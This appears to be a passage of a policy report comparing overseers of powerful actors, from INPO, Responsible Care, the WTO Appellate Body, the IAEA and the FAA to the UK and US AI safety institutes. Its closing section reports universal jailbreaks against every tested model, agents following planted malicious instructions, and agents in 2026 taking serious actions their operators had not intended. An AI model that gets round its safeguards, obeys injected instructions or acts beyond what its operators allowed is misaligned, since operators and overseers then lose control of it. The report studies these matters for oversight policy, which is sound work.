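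The industry improved after INPO began its work. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically in an emergency six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

These improvements made INPO's advice valuable to the companies, and that value is *r* in the compliance rule. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an INPO executive who said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. At that price, avoiding six shutdowns a year would save a plant about $60 million. INPO's entire budget in 2007 was $81.6 million, for about a hundred reactors.

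Other changes also contributed. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulating electricity markets and concentrating reactors under fewer owners were associated with a 10% rise in operating performance. Every American company with a nuclear plant has belonged to INPO from the start, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

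### Peer pressure or the threat of regulation

In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. Rees reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had criticised the plant's managers for years without getting the changes it wanted. After the shutdown, INPO told the plant owner's directors that senior management was the problem, and the chairman and president soon left. Peer pressure had failed until the regulator acted, but it then helped remove executives whom the NRC might have left in place.

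INPO could also use the regulator, the NRC, as a threat. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then carried out its own inspections, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

Fear of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only partly explains why companies followed private standards stricter than the law, because the commission could not shut a plant for missing them. Companies that already met the federal rules must have had other reasons to seek a better rating, such as pride, cheaper insurance and fewer shutdowns. The regulator probably mattered most for the worst plants, while peer pressure and money did more to improve the rest.

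INPO's training standards show how a private rule can become part of a public one. In 1985 the NRC chose to rely on INPO's system for accrediting training programmes instead of writing binding rules. A federal appeals court held in 1990 that Congress had required binding rules, and the NRC issued them in 1993. The NRC now accepts that the accrediting board's standards meet its training rule, according to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). A company that refused accreditation would therefore have to show the NRC some other way that its training meets the rule.

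Neither INPO nor the NRC prevented a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had developed over several years, while INPO's teams kept visiting and the NRC let the company postpone an inspection. INPO then told every plant to study the case and review its own attitude to safety.

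### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry also acted after a disaster. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

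The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than a hundred management practices, but its pollution code did not specify how much companies should reduce pollution. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet part of the code by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and nobody else had to check it. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had not done so.

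King and Lenox tested the programme with data on toxic emissions that factories had to report to the US government. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry.

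Companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than similar non-members. In the main comparison, members also improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. A stricter comparison of the same companies before and after they joined or left found no significant effect, but too few companies changed status for a precise estimate. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and non-members accounted for the faster rate of improvement after 1990.

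The main comparison could be unfair to the programme, because companies that found pollution hard to reduce may have joined for help and might have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also question data that King and Lenox used to estimate factory size, since a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

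To separate the programme's effect from companies' reasons for joining, the researchers looked for influences on membership that would not directly affect pollution at a given plant. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but emissions at Dow's plant in Louisiana should not directly change. The method fails if Dow responds by transferring cleaner technology to Louisiana, which would make the programme look better than it is, or by moving dirty production there, which would make it look worse.

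*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Relative to a plant's size, the increase was 15.1%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year, so the 15.9% increase would cancel nearly four years of progress. An earlier draft with fewer plants found no average effect in most versions of the analysis, and increases of 7–9% in others. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither the draft nor the published paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

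The results for accidents were better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller estimate, 0.66. Companies may have followed the safety codes more faithfully because an explosion destroys their own equipment, while much of the harm from legal emissions falls on other people.

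By 2002 the association had replaced its codes with a new management system and introduced outside verification for part of the programme, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later cited a federal report that credited the research with directly helping to improve the programme. Outside certification became mandatory for all members in 2005.

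Certification produced no clear benefit either. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities. These findings don't rule out a small benefit. But the certifiers mainly checked whether a company had the required management system, and a company with excellent procedures can still pollute heavily.

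The association, now the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that its members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017. Without figures for similar non-members, nobody can tell how much of that fall the programme caused.

### When voluntary standards bind

The table compares the three programmes on the conditions that seem to matter most.

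| | Boiler code | INPO | Responsible Care before outside certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for ignoring it | Lost sales and insurance, then illegality | Disgrace among peers, possible loss of insurance | Expulsion, which the association had not used |
| What inspectors check | The design and construction of each boiler | Plant operations and performance | Nothing, since companies assessed themselves |
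| Who suffers from one member's failure | Mainly the owner, workers, neighbours and insurer | Every nuclear company | Every chemical company's reputation, to some extent |
| Regulator in reserve | State boiler inspectors | The NRC, which can shut a plant | Environmental regulators, who enforced the law but not the codes |

One boiler maker's explosion did little harm to its rivals, yet the boiler code became binding. This suggests that companies don't need to share the losses from an accident if the law and insurers impose strong penalties. Shared losses matter more when companies must police one another, but they are not enough by themselves. Bhopal damaged the whole chemical industry, and Responsible Care still failed to reduce pollution. The nuclear industry had other advantages. It had few companies, and in 1979 most of them sold electricity in protected territories, so they could share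 information without helping a competitor.

Congress later made nuclear companies share more of the losses from an accident. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every reactor owner must contribute, up to a limit for each reactor. That limit was $5 million when INPO began. Congress raised it to $63 million in 1988, and it is now about $160 million. The original limit was too low to explain why the companies founded INPO, but the increases have given them another reason to support it.

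Good measurements are of little use if nobody acts on them. Economists could evaluate Responsible Care because chemical companies had to report their emissions publicly. The industry's trade association could have set limits on the same emissions and expelled members that exceeded them. King and Lenox conclude that such programmes may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", because a trade association faces legal and practical difficulties in punishing its own members. Proposals for auditing AI companies, such as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), would similarly rely on insurers and government buyers to create demand for audits.

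The oil industry tried to copy INPO after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. The co-chairman of the presidential commission on the spill said that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal 2010). In 2011 the industry created the Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for oil companies. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, because doing so would damage its credibility. In a 2015 talk, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, a former head of INPO was still asking why nobody could replicate its system (Ellis 2015).

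INPO's position may be weakening. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Many of these startups have never operated a reactor, so they have not benefited from INPO's advice, and some see it as more red tape. Insurers may eventually press them to join. But the NRC was also planning fewer inspections of existing plants, partly because its chair considered the industry's safety culture so strong. The NRC would then rely more on INPO, whose influence has depended partly on the NRC, a risk familiar from the delegation of aircraft certification to Boeing.

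## How stronger actors retaliate, withdraw or capture the overseer

Many governments and companies have deliberately weakened their overseers. They often prefer methods that look like routine administration, such as leaving a judge's seat empty, because open defiance attracts attention.

| Method | What the overseer loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block appointments | Enough members to decide a case | The United States and the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body |
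| Cut the budget | Staff, travel and time | Southern African officials who would not pay for judges to travel to their tribunal |
| Narrow the jurisdiction | The kinds of case that caused offence | Russia's 1994 law on its Constitutional Court, after Yeltsin had suspended it |
| Refuse access | Evidence | North Korea in 1993, Iran in 2025 |
| Leave | Its legal claim over the actor | North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 |
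| Make the overseer dependent | Its own judgement | Boeing and the US aviation regulator |

Refusing access lowers p in the compliance rule. Blocking appointments goes further, since a court without judges issues no rulings to defy.

### Southern Africa's tribunal

The Southern African Development Community (SADC) opened a tribunal in Windhoek, Namibia, in 2005. Its member states modelled the tribunal on the European Court of Justice, partly to please European donors, and let private citizens sue governments directly. *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa* (Alter, Gathii and Helfer, 2016) traces how one dispute destroyed the tribunal.

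In 2007 Michael Campbell, a white farmer in Zimbabwe, asked the Southern African Development Community Tribunal to stop the government from seizing his land. Another 77 farmers joined the case. After the judges ordered Zimbabwe to leave Campbell alone until they had ruled, supporters of President Robert Mugabe kidnapped and beat him. In November 2008 the Tribunal ruled that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to the courts, discriminated against them by race and failed to compensate them. The judges accepted that a government might lawfully give land to the poor, but found that most of the seized land had gone to members of the ruling party.

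Mugabe called the ruling "absolute nonsense". In June 2009 the judges held Zimbabwe in contempt and referred the matter to the summit of SADC's heads of state. Zimbabwe's justice minister replied with a 42-page memorandum arguing that the Tribunal had never legally existed, because too few states had ratified its protocol. An outside expert commissioned by SADC rejected this argument.

Mugabe's second plan was to leave the Tribunal short of judges. Five judges' terms were due to expire in August 2010, and he had already withdrawn the Zimbabwean judge. Reappointing or replacing them required the consent of every member state, and Mugabe withheld Zimbabwe's. That left four judges, too few to accept new cases. Mugabe told the press that the summit had suspended the Tribunal, though SADC's executive secretary denied it. In its May 2011 communiqué, the summit "reiterated" a moratorium on cases,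 and by mid-2013 the remaining judges' contracts had run out. A new protocol in 2014 confined any future tribunal to disputes between states.

A South African High Court held in 2018 that President Jacob Zuma had violated the country's constitution by joining in the Tribunal's suspension, and the Constitutional Court upheld the judgment (Fabricius, 2025, *SADC makes tentative move to revive suspended Tribunal*). But the Tribunal still has no judges. In June 2026 a farmers' group demanded that SADC's justice ministers appoint some (CITE, 2026, *Regional farmers' group calls for revival of SADC Tribunal*). The ministers agreed only to continue national consultations (The Herald, *SADC ministers adopt laws to boost regional integration*). SADC's communiqué from its August 2026 summit did not mention the Tribunal (SADC, 2026).

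### Two courts that survived

Governments in West and East Africa attacked similar courts in the same decade, with less success.

| | ECOWAS Court (West Africa) | East African Court of Justice | SADC Tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Gambia was responsible for torturing a journalist | Kenya had not held a real election for its seats in the regional legislature | Zimbabwe's land seizures were unlawful |
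| Government's aim | Restrict human rights cases | Abolish the court, then remove its Kenyan judges, then change the treaty | Void the court and its rulings |
| Time from ruling to collective decision | 16 months | 17 days | 45 months |
| Result | No change | An appeals chamber, a two-month limit for filing cases, new grounds for removing judges | No judges, then no private cases |
| Did the government obey? | No | Yes | No, though lawyers collected about $20,000 in South Africa |

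Alter and colleagues credit the difference mainly to regional officials and organised lawyers. When Gambia proposed its restrictions in 2009, the West African secretariat warned the judges and human rights groups before the decisive meetings. Eleven groups issued a joint protest, lawyers filed an emergency suit, and a committee of legal experts recommended rejecting the proposals. In East Africa, Kenya's attorney general drafted the treaty changes himself and got the three member governments to adopt them before opponents could organise. But Uganda and Tanzania refused to abolish the court, and Kenya eventually held the election again.

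SADC's officials gave the Tribunal little help as the dispute went on. Several people told researchers that some officials had worked with Zimbabwe to misreport the summit's decisions. The regional lawyers' association depended on volunteers, and Mugabe could dismiss better-funded groups as fronts for the West.

Other explanations are that Gambia was small and unpopular, while Mugabe was a hero of the struggle against white rule, and that other leaders feared similar lawsuits over land. Alter and colleagues reply that Gambia's proposals were modest enough for its neighbours to accept, and that SADC's justice ministers repeatedly backed compromises that kept private access. Three cases are too few to separate these influences.

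The explanation probably gives too little weight to a difference in the rules on judges' terms. A judge on the West African court whose term has ended stays in office until a successor arrives, but SADC's protocol had no such rule. When West African governments later delayed appointments for several years, their court kept working.

Requiring governments to agree unanimously can protect a court or destroy it. It protected the European Court of Justice because the court's powers stayed the same unless every government agreed to change them. But when governments must also agree unanimously on judges, any one of them can leave a seat empty by blocking an appointment.

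Restraint might well have saved the Tribunal. It could have declined jurisdiction over human rights, because SADC had not adopted a separate protocol on them, or ruled only that the farmers had been denied a hearing. But Zimbabwe was the defendant in most of its cases, so avoiding rulings that offended Mugabe would have left it little to decide. The East African judges made a narrower concession. In 2008 they held that the governments had adopted Kenya's amendments unlawfully, without consulting the public, but left the amendments in force. They went on hearing human rights cases that member states said the court had no power to decide.

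### The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body

Mugabe needed to block only a few judges on a five-year-old court. The United States later used the same method against one of the most powerful international tribunals, which it had helped create.

Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. Under the new World Trade Organization (WTO), a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. If the loser refused to comply, the winner could get permission to raise tariffs in return. A panel heard each dispute first, and either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, whose seven members served four-year terms. Complaints rose from an average of 15.8 a year in 1990–93 to 33.8 in 1995–2000, according to figures cited by Carrubba and Gabel, and the adjudicators ruled against the defending government about 90% of the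 time. But appointing the Appellate Body's members still required consensus.

The United States complained that these members had made new law instead of applying what governments had agreed. The most bitter dispute concerned "zeroing", a way of calculating whether foreign companies sell goods abroad too cheaply. Suppose a company charges 100 at home and sells three identical items in the United States for 90, 100 and 110. Its American price also averages 100, so overall it is not undercutting its home price. Under zeroing, officials count the first sale as 10 too low but count the third as zero instead of 10 too high. They find a shortfall of 10 on sales of 300 and can charge a duty of 3.3%.

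The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. American officials responded that the negotiators had left the question open, and that the anti-dumping agreement required adjudicators to accept any permissible reading by a national authority. They also objected that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, let members finish cases after their terms ended, reviewed findings of fact and treated its own past rulings as precedents. RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* cites Brazil's successful challenge to US cotton subsidies as another source of Washington's resentment.

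Defenders reply that governments wrote vague rules and then asked the Appellate Body to settle disputes about them. It could not send a case back merely because the treaty was unclear, and deciding similar cases alike made its rulings predictable. Some of the procedural complaints were well founded, since the deadline was explicit and the body often missed it. The charge about zeroing is harder to settle because the two sides disagree about what the negotiators agreed to.

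The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of a South Korean member of the WTO's Appellate Body in 2016, citing his decisions. The Trump administration blocked every appointment from 2017, and the Biden administration did the same. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, leaving too few to hear an appeal. Panels still issue rulings, but a government that loses can stop the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal that no one can hear, which lawyers call appealing "into the void".

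In 2020 the European Union, China and other WTO members created a substitute for the organization's appeals process, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Okim and Akpamgbo (2025), in *The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*, explain that it rests on an existing WTO rule that lets governments agree to arbitrate. Members that join promise to use it for appeals in disputes with one another. Arbitrators issued their first award in December 2022, in a dispute over Colombia's duties on European frozen fries. The arrangement cannot bind the United States, which has not joined.

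In April 2026 the United States told other WTO members that they had not addressed its "fundamental concerns" (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026). On 23 June it blocked a request by 130 members to fill the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body, the 98th time it had done so (Kanth, *Trade*, 2026), and later that year it did so for the 100th time (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). Governments still bring cases, and in November Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). If Brazil wins, the United States can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

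The Appellate Body might have delayed the crisis by showing more restraint, for example by meeting its deadlines and accepting zeroing. Any member could veto appointments, so its rulings had to be acceptable to its least tolerant powerful member, even if 130 others were content. But concessions made little difference once the conflict had begun. In 2019 a New Zealand diplomat, David Walker, drafted principles that would have met many of the American objections, and the United States rejected them. The United States has also imposed broad tariffs since 2018 and insists that its national security measures are not open to review. An appeals body would have had to uphold those tariffs to avoid another confrontation, so it would have done little to help the countries subject to them.

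### Nuclear inspectors in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It cannot force its way into a building, and it deferred heavily to governments in its early inspections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) notes that some proposals for AI governance would copy the agency.

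Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count it. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's research centre at Tuwaitha and reported nothing wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave the agency far wider access to Iraq, and inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraqi scientists had done some of the work at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not visited. The agency already had the right to request special inspections elsewhere, but had never used it to look for an undeclared site.

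The inspectors failed because they deferred to Iraq. They had kept their access, and Iraq had complied with most of their requests, because they asked only about what Iraq chose to declare. The agency's governing board then confirmed its right to carry out special inspections, and inspectors began to use satellite images, other governments' intelligence and swabs that pick up tiny traces of uranium. In 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more sites.

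North Korea was the first test of the bolder approach. It declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but samples showed it had done so several times. Satellite images also pointed to two hidden waste sites, and in February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States, and a 1994 agreement froze its known plutonium production in return for fuel and the promise of two reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

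A less demanding agency might have kept inspectors in North Korea without interruption, but the inspectors would have been monitoring a false declaration. By asking for the inspection, the agency exposed the problem to governments that could bargain over it. The freeze lasted eight years, although North Korea secretly pursued uranium enrichment meanwhile.

Iran's cooperation also depended on what other governments offered. In a 2015 agreement, it accepted strict limits and unusually close inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, which removed most of the benefit (r) Iran got from cooperating. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed many of the agency's cameras in 2022.

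On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, mainly because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran accused the agency of preparing the way for the attacks. On 2 July it enacted a law suspending cooperation, and the remaining inspectors left within days. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. That would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further, by the agency's yardstick of roughly 42 kilograms each.

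Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power station. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a way to resume wider inspections, but after UN sanctions returned at the end of that month, Iran said the deal no longer applied. In November the board demanded that Iran account for its enriched uranium, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement. By then the agency had gone five months without verifying the stockpile or entering the bombed sites.

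The board could have postponed its June finding. That would have removed one of Iran's reasons for expelling inspectors, but the bombing would probably have been reason enough. The agency could neither restore the sanctions relief that Iran had received in exchange for giving inspectors access nor protect the sites from attack.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the power that the nuclear inspectors lacked, because no airliner can legally carry passengers in the United States without its approval. But the agency had come to depend on Boeing's own engineers, so Boeing did not need to attack it.

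The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf, since it can't hire enough specialists to examine every part. In 2009, Boeing joined a system that let it choose and manage these employees. About 1,500 worked in Boeing's unit, which an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, or 32%. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

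One system on the new plane, MCAS, could push the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and during development Boeing let it move the tail much further than first planned. Boeing wanted airlines to avoid expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if regulators required it. In March 2016 Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had made the system more powerful.

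On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. In December the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157. China grounded the plane the next day, and many other countries did the same before the FAA grounded it on 13 March.

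In its September 2020 report, the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, for example over protecting the rudder cables from engine debris. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who worked on the FAA's behalf reported possible undue pressure. Some employees in this role knew but did not tell the FAA that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to an MCAS failure in a simulator, a delay Boeing considered long enough to cause a catastrophe.

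Capture doesn't explain everything, because Boeing withheld information that a stricter regulator might also have missed. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound, and US airlines had an excellent safety record in the decade before the crashes. But these facts don't explain why FAA managers made decisions against the advice of their own staff, or why the planes kept flying after December 2018, when the FAA had its own estimate of the danger and full legal power to act on it.

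The FAA had stayed on good terms with Boeing by showing restraint, while its control over the company weakened. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf and outlawed interference with their work. The FAA became stricter after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024, and it capped production of the plane at 38 a month. In September 2025 it gave Boeing back part of the job of certifying that each finished MAX was safe to fly, and in October it raised the cap to 42.

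## AI safety institutes and independent evaluators: powers and record

Unlike Boeing's airliners, AI models need no government approval before release. In Britain and the United States, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are allowed to release a model without any government body examining it. The European Union's AI Office can demand information from developers and fine those that refuse, but it doesn't license models either. Government testers in London and Washington see new models before release only because the developers let them.

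### How pre-deployment testing works

In pre-deployment testing, outside testers examine an AI model before its release. The developer usually gives them remote access to a nearly finished version for a few days or weeks. The model runs on the developer's computers, so the testers never hold a copy and the developer can end their access.

Some tests measure what the model can do. Testers may build a simulated company network and see how far the model can break into it, or ask it to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure and have biologists grade the answer. Other tests measure the safeguards. Testers try to get the model to help with something it should refuse, such as producing a pathogen. A technique that works on almost any forbidden request is called a universal jailbreak.

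Testers also need the right kind of access. When a model refuses a question about nerve agents, testers can't tell whether it knows the answer, so they learn more if the developer also gives them access to a version that never refuses. To attack the safeguards thoroughly, they need to know how the developer monitors its users.

A short testing period limits what evaluators can find. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 attempts at a task. With 500 attempts, evaluators have a 39% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). They need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. If each attempt takes an hour and they can run 20 at once, 500 attempts take about a day and 3,000 take more than six days, so five days of access would be too short to reach 95% for even this one task.

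The British and American institutes can't compel developers to cooperate. The developer decides which version of a model to share, for how long, and whether to act on the results. The institutes' first published joint test examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They found that they could routinely get around the built-in safeguards they tried, but warned that their findings were preliminary. They published the results in November 2024, about four weeks after the model became available.

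### The UK AI Security Institute

In 2023 the British government promised £100 million for a new taskforce on advanced AI, and that November Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The same month, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, leading developers made a non-binding agreement to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the big developers had still not given the institute early access to new models.

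The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers told it to focus on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. That year the institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, some of whom came from the companies whose models it tests.

The institute advises the government and does not regulate anybody. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament in April, described the institute's role as building an evidence base on AI risks to inform the government's decisions. Narayan added that the government preferred to regulate most AI where people use it, so a medical regulator, for example, would deal with AI in medicine.

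The institute publishes much of its research. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. The researchers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but finding them was becoming harder. They needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

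Models' hacking ability has grown quickly. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a September statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) cited tests that the institute had published in May. They showed that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, had doubled every five months since late 2024, which is a 5.3-fold increase per year. Most of the newest models were well above that trend. The institute's earlier estimate, in its December report, was a doubling time of about eight months, or a 2.8-fold increase per year.

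*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute highly effective, crediting it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment testing and attracting skilled staff on lower salaries than companies pay. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, its free testing software, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies. The vulnerability count comes from the annual report of the institute's parent department, and the count does not show how serious the flaws were or how many the developers fixed.

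Testing can also go wrong. Over the summer of 2026, AI agents working on tasks for hours or days took serious actions that their operators had not intended. Narayan told Parliament that OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself had reported such incidents.

### Seventeen days without new models

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had completed their own reviews. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on governments to "pace the frontier".

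The Trump administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share unreleased models with the institute. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately commented. The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models and credited "work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

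Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is exactly the time between the two newspaper reports. The White House must have made its request before Politico heard about it, so the interruption may have lasted longer.

The companies had no legal duty to share their models with the institute, and the White House had only asked them not to. When the two governments made conflicting requests, the companies seem to have followed their own government's. Reuters saw the reversal as part of a softer American line on AI safety, since Trump's new AI task force had announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

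### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

British ministers had begun to look at legal powers before the interruption. On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Parliament was already considering the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of essential services such as hospitals and utilities. On 12 October, the government said it would consider using the bill and the wider rules to deal with AI systems that evade human oversight. It also wanted a way to identify and report near misses, meaning incidents that could have caused serious harm but didn't.

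A week later the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would consult the industry and set the details in secondary legislation, the regulations they make under powers in an Act.

In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that the amendment would do far more, giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refused. On this reading, the law could reach foreign developers through their customers, since an American developer could count as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data centre used its model. Smith also complained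 that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause, on 26 October.

Both descriptions may be accurate. A government can want a power to investigate incidents and still draft it broadly enough to cover much else. The exact scope will depend on the later regulations. At least one member of the House of Lords had questioned how much the bill let ministers change by regulation. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, from the bill's Grand Committee stage, includes a proposal by Lord Clement-Jones to stop ministers from using regulations to alter the consultation and parliamentary scrutiny that a code of practice must go through.

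Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote on 17 November that the institute still had no legal power to make companies share their models. Even after the bill becomes law, the government's amendment will have little practical effect until ministers write the regulations.

Smith warns that regulation could cost Britain access to new models, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The British figure is hard to attribute to AI regulation, because Britain had no general law on frontier models. Data protection rules or ordinary commercial planning may explain some of the delays.

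The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its own report, *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security*, in November. Governments normally answer select committee reports within two months, so ministers should have to respond publicly early in 2027.

### The American centre

The American institute is as old as the British one and has been renamed twice. President Joe Biden's administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after release.

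The US AI Safety Institute's first director left in February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office. That June the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept the voluntary agreements and went on testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it also became responsible for assessing foreign models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

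The centre's third and current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), reflects Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". On 29 September 2026 he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which announced "the Era of Super Intelligence".

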